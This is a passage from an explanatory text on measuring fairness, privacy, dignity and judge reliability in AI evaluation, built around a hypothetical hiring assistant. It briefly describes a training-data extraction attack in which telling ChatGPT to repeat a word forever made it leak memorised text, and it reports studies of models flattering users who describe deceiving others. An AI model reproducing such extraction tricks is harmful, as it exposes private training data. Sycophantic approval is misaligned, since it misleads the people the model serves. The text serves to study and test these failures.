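Jacobs and Wallach treat a measure's consequences as part of its validity, which isn't an obvious choice, since an accurate test can be put to bad use. They follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued that using a measure changes how people understand the construct. If districts dismiss teachers over test results for long enough, "good teacher" may come to mean one whose pupils do well on tests.

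People can also disagree about what a test should measure, not just whether it is valid. The maker of COMPAS and the tool's critics defended two incompatible fairness formulas, and Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a dispute about which kind of fairness matters. More accurate measurement would not resolve it, and the mathematics made it harder for defendants to take part.

### Choosing a measure as an act of governance

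Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, concludes that choosing a measure is a governance decision, even when the people choosing it think of it as a technical one. Suppose a company looking for good employees measures quality by average salary over the past three years. Women and members of racial minorities whom earlier employers underpaid will then count as worse workers. The measure works like a policy of preferring White men, even though no manager has adopted one.

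Some of these decisions are made inside a system, such as allowing only two values for gender in a database, and others are about the system, such as when a company may call its ranking fair. Jacobs warns that calling a system fair under a narrow definition can make inequality worse, because unequal results are then labeled fair.

A measure can also change the behaviour of the people it applies to. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The respect criterion requires the assistant to answer every direct question or pass it to a recruiter. If the vendor's payment depended on meeting this criterion, the vendor could have the assistant send every awkward question to a recruiter. The assistant would do well on the test even though applicants might wait a week for an answer.

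Jacobs's argument is conceptual, but the health-care case supports it well. Apparently nobody decided that Black patients should have to be sicker than White patients to get extra help, but the decision to predict costs had that effect. Making that decision openly would have let doctors and patients object, though it would not have settled whose view should prevail.

### Agreement between raters

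One form of reliability is stability over time. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores must have reflected something else.

For the hiring assistant's respect test, agreement between raters matters more. Suppose two raters read the same 200 conversations and each passes 90% of them, with these results:

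| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Rater A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 180 conversations, or 90%. But raters who passed nine conversations in ten at random, without reading them, would also agree most of the time. Both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the conversations and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

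κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The value of 0.44, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, reflects the raters' disagreement over which conversations fail. Of the 30 conversations that at least one rater failed, both failed only ten. Under the companies' rule that one objection is enough, 15% of the conversations fail, three times the 5% limit. If a failure required both raters to object, the figure would be exactly 5%.

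Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If each rater had passed half the conversations and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80. Some statisticians therefore consider kappa too low when one answer is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that corrects for less chance agreement in such cases, is 0.88 for the table above. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports both statistics, which is sensible when they can differ so much. Publishing the full table is better still, because readers can see how often the raters agreed on a failure.

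### Language models as judges

Two people can read 200 conversations, but not all the conversations that 30,000 applicants have in a year. Many testers therefore give the instructions and the conversation to a second language model, called a judge, and ask it for a verdict.

With clear instructions, a judge can agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge that looked for violations of a written rubric agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with norms of research integrity, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the human consensus in 90.8% of 997 cases. Raw agreement was about the same as in the worked example, but kappa was 0.857 because chance alone would have produced agreement in only about 36% of cases.

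Averages can hide poor agreement on particular criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three LLM judges with the human consensus on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The vote's kappa was 0.74 overall, but 0.97 on the criterion "No Referral" and 0.34 on "Embellishes". The vote did no better overall than the best single judge, whose kappa was 0.75.

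Judges can also be too lenient. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, the judge rated the psychological grounding of replies on average 0.56 points higher than one human rater did and 0.94 points higher than another, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four judges accepted more replies than the stricter clinician did in a sample of 50. Checking whether the judges agreed with each other would not have exposed this, because they were all lenient. The human raters also differed, accepting between 52% and 70% of the replies, so a developer could make a medical system look safer by choosing a lenient rater.

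Most researchers validate a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings, which is a check of convergent validity. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the human ratings are often poor. They examined how studies had used SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later researchers gave judges different definitions of fluency, or none, along with scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. When two sets of scores rest on different definitions, agreement between them is weak evidence that either set is valid.

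This objection doesn't apply to every study. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated the same material, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967. If a judge's ratings differ from those of such a group, inconsistency among the people is an unlikely explanation.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Their judges decided whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers edited the claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the style or format, so the verdict should stay the same. Others changed the meaning, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins, so the verdict should change. Human annotators, rather than a model, decided which edits changed the correct verdict.

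At comparable levels of stability, the seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader than when it made the claim more confident. A judge that always gave the same verdict would be perfectly stable, so researchers who test only for stability can't distinguish it from a judge that also responds to relevant edits.

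Judging scientific claims is subtle, and judges may find an insult easier to spot. The hiring companies could test this with the same method by reformatting some courteous replies, inserting a condescending phrase into others, and seeing which edits change the verdict.

Even a capable judge will give wrong results if testers give it the wrong criterion. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of AI agents working in teams. The researchers wanted to count false assertions, but the judge counted every statement that was incompatible with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them the same way. Similarly, a judge that looked for demeaning words might fail the hiring assistant for quoting an applicant's complaint about an insult.

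*LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes that people who use judges document them by answering a set of guiding questions. For the hiring assistant, the most useful entries would be the definition of "demeaning" and the results for each indicator, since a judge could have high overall agreement and still fail on the hardest indicator.

### Metrics that behave badly

A mathematical formula avoids disagreement between raters, but it can still produce misleading scores. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, summarise their studies of fairness metrics for recommender systems, the software that suggests products, articles or jobs. Researchers have used more than 30 such metrics. Some can't be computed on certain data because they require division by zero. Others are supposed to range from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) but can't reach either end. If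 the real range is 0.3 to 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks moderately fair but is close to the worst possible.

Some metrics stay near 0 however unfair the recommendations are, which is more dangerous because a score near 0 suggests fairness. The researchers also found that measuring fairness between groups can't replace measuring fairness between individuals. The hiring assistant could treat women and men equally on average while treating similar women very differently.

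Rampisela and colleagues corrected several of the formulas and rescaled them so that 0 and 1 correspond to the fairest and least fair cases. For new metrics, they recommend asking which inputs make the calculation invalid, what the real range is, which inputs produce the extreme scores, how sensitive the metric is to changes, and whether it duplicates an existing one. These questions are about how a formula behaves, so a metric could do well on all five and still have little to do with fairness, but they take little effort to answer. Before trusting a good score for the hiring assistant, the vendor could run the metric on an invented ranking with every woman at the bottom and check whether the score gets worse.

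## Testing duties to people

Researchers have measured fairness more than any other duty to people, mostly by comparing how a system treats two groups. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, imagines 100 job applicants in blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 in red shoes, 20 of them qualified. Suppose a hiring assistant recommends 50 applicants in blue shoes, 40 of them qualified, and 20 in red shoes, 16 of them qualified.

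| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended and qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants recommended) | 50% | 20% |
| Miss rate (share of qualified applicants not recommended) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (share of unqualified applicants recommended) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Precision (share of recommended applicants who are qualified) | 80% | 80% |

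### Four definitions of fairness between groups

In the formulas below, R = 1 means the assistant recommends an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and A is the applicant's group.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(R = 1 | A = blue) = P(R = 1 | A = red). The assistant fails, with 50% and 20%.
- Equal opportunity requires that qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups: P(R = 1 | Y = 1, A = blue) = P(R = 1 | Y = 1, A = red). The assistant passes, with 80% in each.
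- Equalised odds requires equal opportunity and also equal false positive rates: P(R = 1 | Y = 0, A = blue) = P(R = 1 | Y = 0, A = red). The assistant fails, with 20% and 5%.
- Predictive parity requires that a recommendation be equally reliable for both groups: P(Y = 1 | R = 1, A = blue) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, A = red). The assistant passes, with 80% in each.

The vendor could accurately advertise this assistant as fair under two accepted definitions, and a critic could just as accurately call it unfair under the other two.

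Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A company can achieve demographic parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will if the model was trained on few examples from one group and its predictions for that group are little better than guesses. An assistant that recommended every qualified applicant and nobody else would fail demographic parity if the groups had different proportions of qualified applicants. Hiding group membership from the model doesn't help much, because other details in an application, such as a first name or membership of a women's football club, often reveal it.

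But demographic parity is easier to test, because a tester needs to know only who applied and who got through. The other three definitions require knowing who was qualified. The employer learns how well the people it hired do the job, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, so it usually has to rely on a proxy such as recruiters' past judgements. If those recruiters underrated red applicants, more than 20 of them were qualified, and the assistant's miss rates only appear equal.

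### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is a looser version of demographic parity. It comes from guidelines that four US agencies adopted in 1978 and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) applies to hiring and promotion. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The assistant's ratio is 20/50 = 0.4, half the threshold. To reach 0.8, it would have to either raise the number of red applicants it recommends to 40, at least half of them unqualified, or cut the number of blue applicants to 25 and miss at least half of the qualified ones. New York City's bias-audit law also requires employers to publish ratios of this kind.

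Under the guidelines, 80% is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. Failing the rule doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it validly measures what the job requires. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

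The agencies usually look at the whole selection process before its parts. If recruiters added enough red applicants by hand to bring the final ratio above 0.8, the agencies would not normally examine the assistant's ranking. That is a reasonable use of an inspector's time, but a vendor shouldn't cite the final ratio as evidence that its ranking is fair.

Ratios also give odd results when acceptance rates are very high or very low. A process that accepts 96% of one group and 99% of another passes easily, although it rejects people from the first group four times as often. Yet acceptance rates of 1.5% and 2% fail, even though the difference is one applicant in 200.

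The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that their framework is inconsistent with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and the Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its own rules on 31 July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for a final rule, which would take effect in January 2027, and noted that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the law behind them in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She says that the test for any screening device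 under the Civil Rights Act still works for software: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

### Why the definitions conflict

The vendor can't make the assistant meet all four definitions. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why, using an identity that follows from the definitions of the error rates.

Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p is qualified. This share is the group's base rate. The assistant finds (1 − FNR) × p × N of the qualified applicants, where FNR, the false negative rate, is the miss rate. If its precision is PPV (positive predictive value), it also recommends (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified applicants for every qualified one. Multiplying these gives the number of unqualified people it recommends, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate:

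FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the blue group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the red group. Precision and miss rate are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p). If two groups have different base rates but equal precision and equal miss rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the assistant never recommends an unqualified applicant or never finds a qualified one.

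The vendor could equalise the false positive rates by recommending 12 more unqualified red applicants, perhaps at random. The assistant would then satisfy equalised odds, but the selection ratio would still be only 0.64. Only 16 of the 32 red applicants it recommended would be qualified, a precision of 50% compared with 80% for blue. Recruiters would soon notice and have a reason to take red recommendations less seriously.

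Chouldechova was writing about the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable White defendants to be labelled high-risk. The tool's maker replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) was about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the false positive rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Both sides' figures were correct, and no recalibration of the tool could have satisfied both.

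Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70% are in fact positive (here, qualified).
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
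- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. To see why, let x be the average score of qualified people and y the average score of unqualified people. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If the groups have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

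The theorem applies to human judges as well as software, so an employer can't avoid it by going back to recruiters. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict even two at a time, and extends the analysis to every finite checklist of fairness criteria.

### Three replies to the impossibility results

Many researchers respond that a tester should choose the definition that suits the decision. A false positive from COMPAS can keep somebody in jail, so a gap in false positive rates is a serious complaint. In hiring, a false positive gives an unqualified person an interview, while a false negative denies a qualified person a job. That favours equal opportunity, which the assistant meets. The other view has some merit, though, because an unqualified blue applicant is four times as likely as an unqualified red one to get an interview,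 and some unqualified people who get interviews are hired.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that many of the usual fairness metrics are special cases of equality of opportunity, an idea from political philosophy that separates circumstances, which shouldn't affect how people fare, from effort, which may. Somebody who insists on demographic parity is in effect attributing the whole difference between 50 and 20 qualified applicants to circumstances.

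Real disputes depend on this choice. Napolitano describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed job advertisements on Facebook in France without targeting either sex. Women made up 93% of the people who saw the advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw the one for mechanics. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that its algorithm shows advertisements to the people most likely to be interested. Figures like these could be acceptable under a standard like equal opportunity, which compares only interested men with interested women. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France nevertheless found the system discriminatory in 2025.

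Choosing a fairness metric by context leaves open who makes the choice. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, found no specific fairness metric in the Act, and the draft European standard on bias leaves the choice to the provider. Statistics can't determine which metric to use. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point out that equal error rates often benefit one group and predictive parity the other, and that neither formula contains information about whose errors matter more.

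Another reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for models that came close to equality between groups on several metrics at once. When base rates differed moderately, they found many models that nearly equalised false positives, misses and precision, and experiments on five real datasets supported this. Such models were often easier to find when there were fewer places to fill. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use.

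This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that as the tolerance shrinks toward zero, the data must come ever closer to perfect prediction or equal base rates. A fixed tolerance of 5 points is far from that limit. But the blue and red groups' base rates differ by 30 points, which is more than moderate. If the assistant improved until precision was 90% and the miss rate 10% in both groups, Chouldechova's identity would give false positive rates of 10% and 2.5%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 7.5, which would meet a tolerance of 10 points but not one of 5.

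Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. For scores that are correct on average across the whole population, they prove that

imbalance between groups + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × [P(blue | qualified) − P(blue | unqualified)]

where both terms on the left are weighted sums. They call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. In the example, blue applicants are 50 of the 70 qualified people (71%) and 50 of the 130 unqualified ones (38%), so the bracket is 0.33. The vendor can't change that without changing who applies, but it can reduce the error. Any adjustment that leaves the error as it was only swaps one kind of unfairness for another, and an adjustment that makes predictions worse increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin found in experiments that many popular fairness fixes do mostly swap.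 The terms carry plus and minus signs, however, so a bias against red applicants at one score can cancel a bias against blue applicants at another. A tester should look at the separate terms as well as their sum.

The remaining reply is to change the base rates. The theorems take these as given, but they can shift because people respond to how institutions treat them. Penn and Patty describe a two-step design that first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising some decisions, and then adjusts the rewards or penalties attached to each decision until both groups behave alike. The base rates are then equal, and the conflict disappears. The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. Income-scaled fines already work this way, and many people accept them. An employer that offered red recruits a larger bonus to encourage more of them to train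 would find the policy harder to defend, and in many countries would be breaking the law if the groups were men and women.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) goes further and argues for addressing the inequalities around a decision as well as reforming the decision rule. If red applicants mostly lack a forklift licence because the course is expensive, the logistics company could pay for the course. This would be hard to fault mathematically, but it takes years, and it wouldn't count towards any fairness test of the assistant in the meantime.

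### Fairness between individuals

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. Similarity is hard to measure. Somebody has to decide whether an applicant with six years of experience and a two-year gap is similar to one with six unbroken years, and most of the dispute about fairness is over that decision. Rampisela and colleagues explain that researchers on recommender systems often avoid the decision by calculating how much the benefit varies across all users. This method counts even well-founded differences between people as unfair.

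Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision be the same as it would have been if the applicant had belonged to another group. Suppose a woman worked part-time for two years after having a child. Changing only "female" to "male" on her application leaves the part-time years in place, but a man with her abilities might never have worked part-time. A tester therefore needs a causal model of how sex affects careers, and people can disagree about every causal link in that model.

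It is hard to test fairness without making some causal assumption. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical statistics for groups, predictions and outcomes even though most people would judge their fairness differently, because the underlying causes differ. No test that uses only those statistics can distinguish the two situations.

### Fairness in generated text

The metrics described so far require a decision and, in most cases, a correct answer, and the assistant's chat provides neither. The assistant writes a different reply to every applicant, the applicant's group may be visible only in her name or way of writing, and it is often unclear whether a sentence helped or harmed her. Testers have therefore turned to other methods.

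One test is to send a model two prompts that are identical except for a name, a pronoun or another sign of group membership, and compare the results. Social scientists have long tested employers this way with invented CVs. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had language models match CVs to job descriptions, and varied the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11.1%.

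Newer models showed the opposite pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers asked several commercial and open models whether to interview a candidate. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates. A finding of little bias with somebody else's prompts is therefore weak evidence that a company's own hiring assistant is fair. The hiring companies should run paired tests with their real vacancies and instructions, and check for bias in either direction.

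A name can suggest age, class and religion as well as sex or ethnicity, so a tester who swaps the names on a CV may not know which of these the model responded to. Because everything else in the CV stays the same, the test also can't detect whether the model disadvantages mainly women by penalizing part-time work.

Stereotype tests look for assumptions about groups. In *BBQ*, a widely used set of questions by Parrish and colleagues (2022), a short story mentions two people from different groups, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and the model is asked which of them was bad with phones. In one version, the story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. In another, the story does contain the answer, and the test checks whether the model still gives the stereotypical answer when the story contradicts it. These questions are easy to score because each has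 a correct answer. However, applicants seldom ask the assistant multiple-choice questions, and a model can do well on them while writing condescending replies.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) examines three popular metrics for free text. Marked Persons counts the words that distinguish descriptions of a marginalised group from descriptions of a dominant one. Psycholinguistic Norms adds up emotional ratings of individual words. Counterfactual Sentiment Bias compares how positive a model's responses to paired prompts are. In the paper's example, a sentence about a friend who is a baker continues happily and scores 0.97, while the same sentence about an accountant goes on to describe problems and scores 0.17, a distance of 0.8.

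Truong and colleagues found that the three metrics measure different things on incomparable scales, and that none has a threshold for acceptable performance. A sentiment score will also miss patronising praise, since praise is positive. All three metrics assume that every group should get the same treatment, which is doubtful for occupations. A story about an exhausted janitor may be a stereotype or may just be about a hard job. Automatic classifiers can also add biases. The researchers cite a finding that toxicity detectors flagged speech from minority groups about twice as often as other content.

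They propose starting instead from a principle called fair equality of chances. A system satisfies it if people who are alike in the ways that matter morally have the same distribution of benefits and harms, whatever their other characteristics:

F(benefit | s, d) = F(benefit | s′, d)

Here d stands for the factors that justify different treatment, such as need or merit, and s and s′ are two sets of characteristics that don't justify it, such as two ethnic origins. F is the whole distribution of benefits, so a system would fail if it gave two groups the same average help but gave one group reliable answers and the other a mix of excellent and useless ones.

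To apply this to the chat, the companies have to decide what counts as a benefit and what may and may not justify a difference. They might define the benefit as a correct and complete answer. The vacancy and the question asked may justify different answers, but sex, religion and ethnic origin may not. Fluency in the language of the chat is harder to classify. Truong and colleagues accept that it might reasonably affect access to some services, but not to essential functions, and learning the closing date is surely essential for an applicant. The companies could then send the chat the same hundred questions in fluent and in broken German and compare how many answers are right.

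The principle doesn't determine what belongs in d, and the researchers don't claim it does, but it lets applicants object to the choice.

### Privacy

Privacy has a definition with a mathematical guarantee. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, introduced differential privacy, which limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model with added noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

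P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy. The parameter δ (delta) allows for some probability that the guarantee fails, and engineers set it very low. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000.

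Suppose a colleague of Anna's thinks there is a 1% chance that she applied to the logistics company. If the vendor trains its ranking model with ε = 1, nothing the colleague learns from the model can raise this estimate above about 2.7%. With ε = 8, it could rise to about 97%. The vendor could advertise "differential privacy" in either case, so a requirement that uses the phrase without a value for ε guarantees almost nothing.

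A survey technique older than the definition shows how the noise works. Say the employer wants to know how many applicants have a disability. Each applicant's phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. An applicant with a disability is then only three times as likely to send a "yes" as one without, which corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The employer can still estimate the share p of applicants who have a disability, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5p. If 30% of the answers are "yes", the estimate of p is 10%. The noise makes this estimate less accurate. With 1,000 applicants, its standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if every phone had sent the true answer.

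Engineers get a comparable guarantee for a model by limiting the influence of each example during training and adding noise at every step. This also reduces accuracy. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that the loss is greatest for groups with few examples, so a vendor that strengthens privacy may weaken fairness. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's record. If it covers single applications and Anna has applied ten times, her ε is ten times as high.

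Most vendors offer no such guarantee, so testers attack the model and see what leaks. In a membership inference attack, the tester tries to tell which records were in the training data. Differential privacy limits how well anyone can do this: the attack's true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. An attack can therefore disprove a vendor's privacy claim. If it correctly identifies 20% of the applicants in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those outside it, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, so a vendor's claim that ε = 1 is wrong. With small samples, the tester would have to allow for chance. Carlini and colleagues (2022) recommend judging attacks at low false positive rates, because an attack that does little better than guessing on average may still expose a few people with near certainty.

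In an extraction attack, the tester tries to make the model reproduce its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and checked 1,800 passages they suspected came from its training data. They confirmed 604, some of which contained names, telephone numbers and addresses.

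A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. ChatGPT seemed to resist attempts to extract its training data, and would have passed a test that used only the older attacks. But when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) told it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to print training data instead. They recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries.

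Neither the guarantee nor the attacks cover everything that applicants mean by privacy. Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning that gaps of a certain length usually mean parental leave and then applying this to Anna, because the pattern would be there without her record. It also doesn't address whether the employer should have collected the data. The most likely breach may have nothing to do with training. If Anna tells the chat assistant about her depression when she asks to move an interview, and the assistant includes it in its summary for the recruiter, the system could still pass every formal privacy test. Testers can check for this by inventing applicants who confide something irrelevant, then searching the summaries for it.

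### Dignity, autonomy and wellbeing

Dignity, autonomy and wellbeing have no formula comparable to ε. Testers mostly either ask people how they feel, using questionnaires that psychologists have validated, or simulate conversations and judge how the system behaves.

Questionnaires are the more direct method, since whether an applicant felt humiliated is largely for her to say. But an applicant who has just been turned down for a job she wanted may rate any messenger badly, and applicants who quit partway through the chat never see the questionnaire. The employer could deal with the first problem by randomly assigning applicants to the assistant or a recruiter and comparing the answers of rejected applicants in both groups. Expectations also differ. Someone employers have ignored for years may be grateful for an automatic reply that another applicant finds insulting, and her high score isn't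 strong evidence that the company treated her with dignity.

The largest experiments concern general chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Participants completed scales measuring loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In every version of the experiment, those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less. The voices seemed to help at first, compared with text, but the advantage faded at high levels of use.

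The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to use it. Lonely people may have talked to it more, so the link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which caused the other. The study also can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because all of them used one.

A deeper problem with asking users is that they may prefer a model that harms them, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. When people described something they had done, the 11 models tested approved of their actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make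 up with the other person. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again, so a developer that measured wellbeing by satisfaction would have preferred the flattering model.

Simulated conversations avoid relying on users to judge replies that may flatter them. *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), uses language models to write users' messages and to score the replies on six aspects of autonomy, including whether an assistant asks for missing information, leaves important decisions to the user and refrains from steering the user's values. The researchers found that support for users' autonomy was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but scored worst on refraining from steering users' values, a weakness that a single combined score would have hidden.

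For the hiring assistant, a tester could invent applicants who want a warehouse job close to home and count how often the assistant pushes them toward a vacancy that the company finds harder to fill. This is a usable criterion for autonomy, and it takes little effort to check before release. But invented applicants don't need the money, get tired after the fourth suggestion or regret giving in, so the count measures how often the assistant pushes but not how many real people would give in. To learn that, the employer would have to ask the people it hired whether they got the job they had come for.

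## Testing duties to society

To test duties to people, evaluators look for a bad reply, an unfair rejection or an unhappy applicant. A breach of a duty to society, such as the hiring assistant's duty to avoid deepening inequality, appears in a population or an institution, such as a labour market or an electorate, and may not show in any single output. Most of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected assess a model or its output on its own, so they may miss such a breach.

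Duties to society are hard to test for three reasons. First, some effects appear only in aggregate. If an assistant steers one applicant away from a small employer, little happens, but if it steers every applicant away, the employer closes. A tester can deal with these effects by examining groups. Second, some effects come late. An assistant that prefers experienced applicants may look excellent for years, until the industry runs short of experienced people because nobody trained beginners. A tester can wait for such effects or find an early sign of them. Third, most effects have many causes. Unemployment in Mombasa, for example, also depends on interest rates, port traffic and other companies' software. The tester has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system, which is usually the hardest part.

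### A million good letters

Suppose the vendor adds a feature that writes cover letters, and a million applicants use it to apply to thousands of employers. Every letter is accurate, courteous and relevant to the vacancy, so testers who read the letters one at a time pass them all. But the letters are nearly identical. An employer who used to learn something from a careful letter now receives 300 of them and can't tell which applicants are any good, a problem that rewriting one letter would not fix.

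Whether a test catches this depends on its unit of measurement.

| Unit | Question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | Is it accurate, courteous and relevant? | Pass |
| One applicant | Does the feature improve her chances? | Pass, at least while few others use it |
| All letters for one vacancy | How alike are they? | Fail |
| All letters for one vacancy, with the applicants' abilities | Can the employer still pick out the better applicants? | Fail |

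To measure how alike the letters are, a tester can turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. A common method, TF-IDF, gives high values to words that are frequent in the letter but rare elsewhere. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 if the letters use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The sameness S of n letters is the average over all pairs:

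S = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

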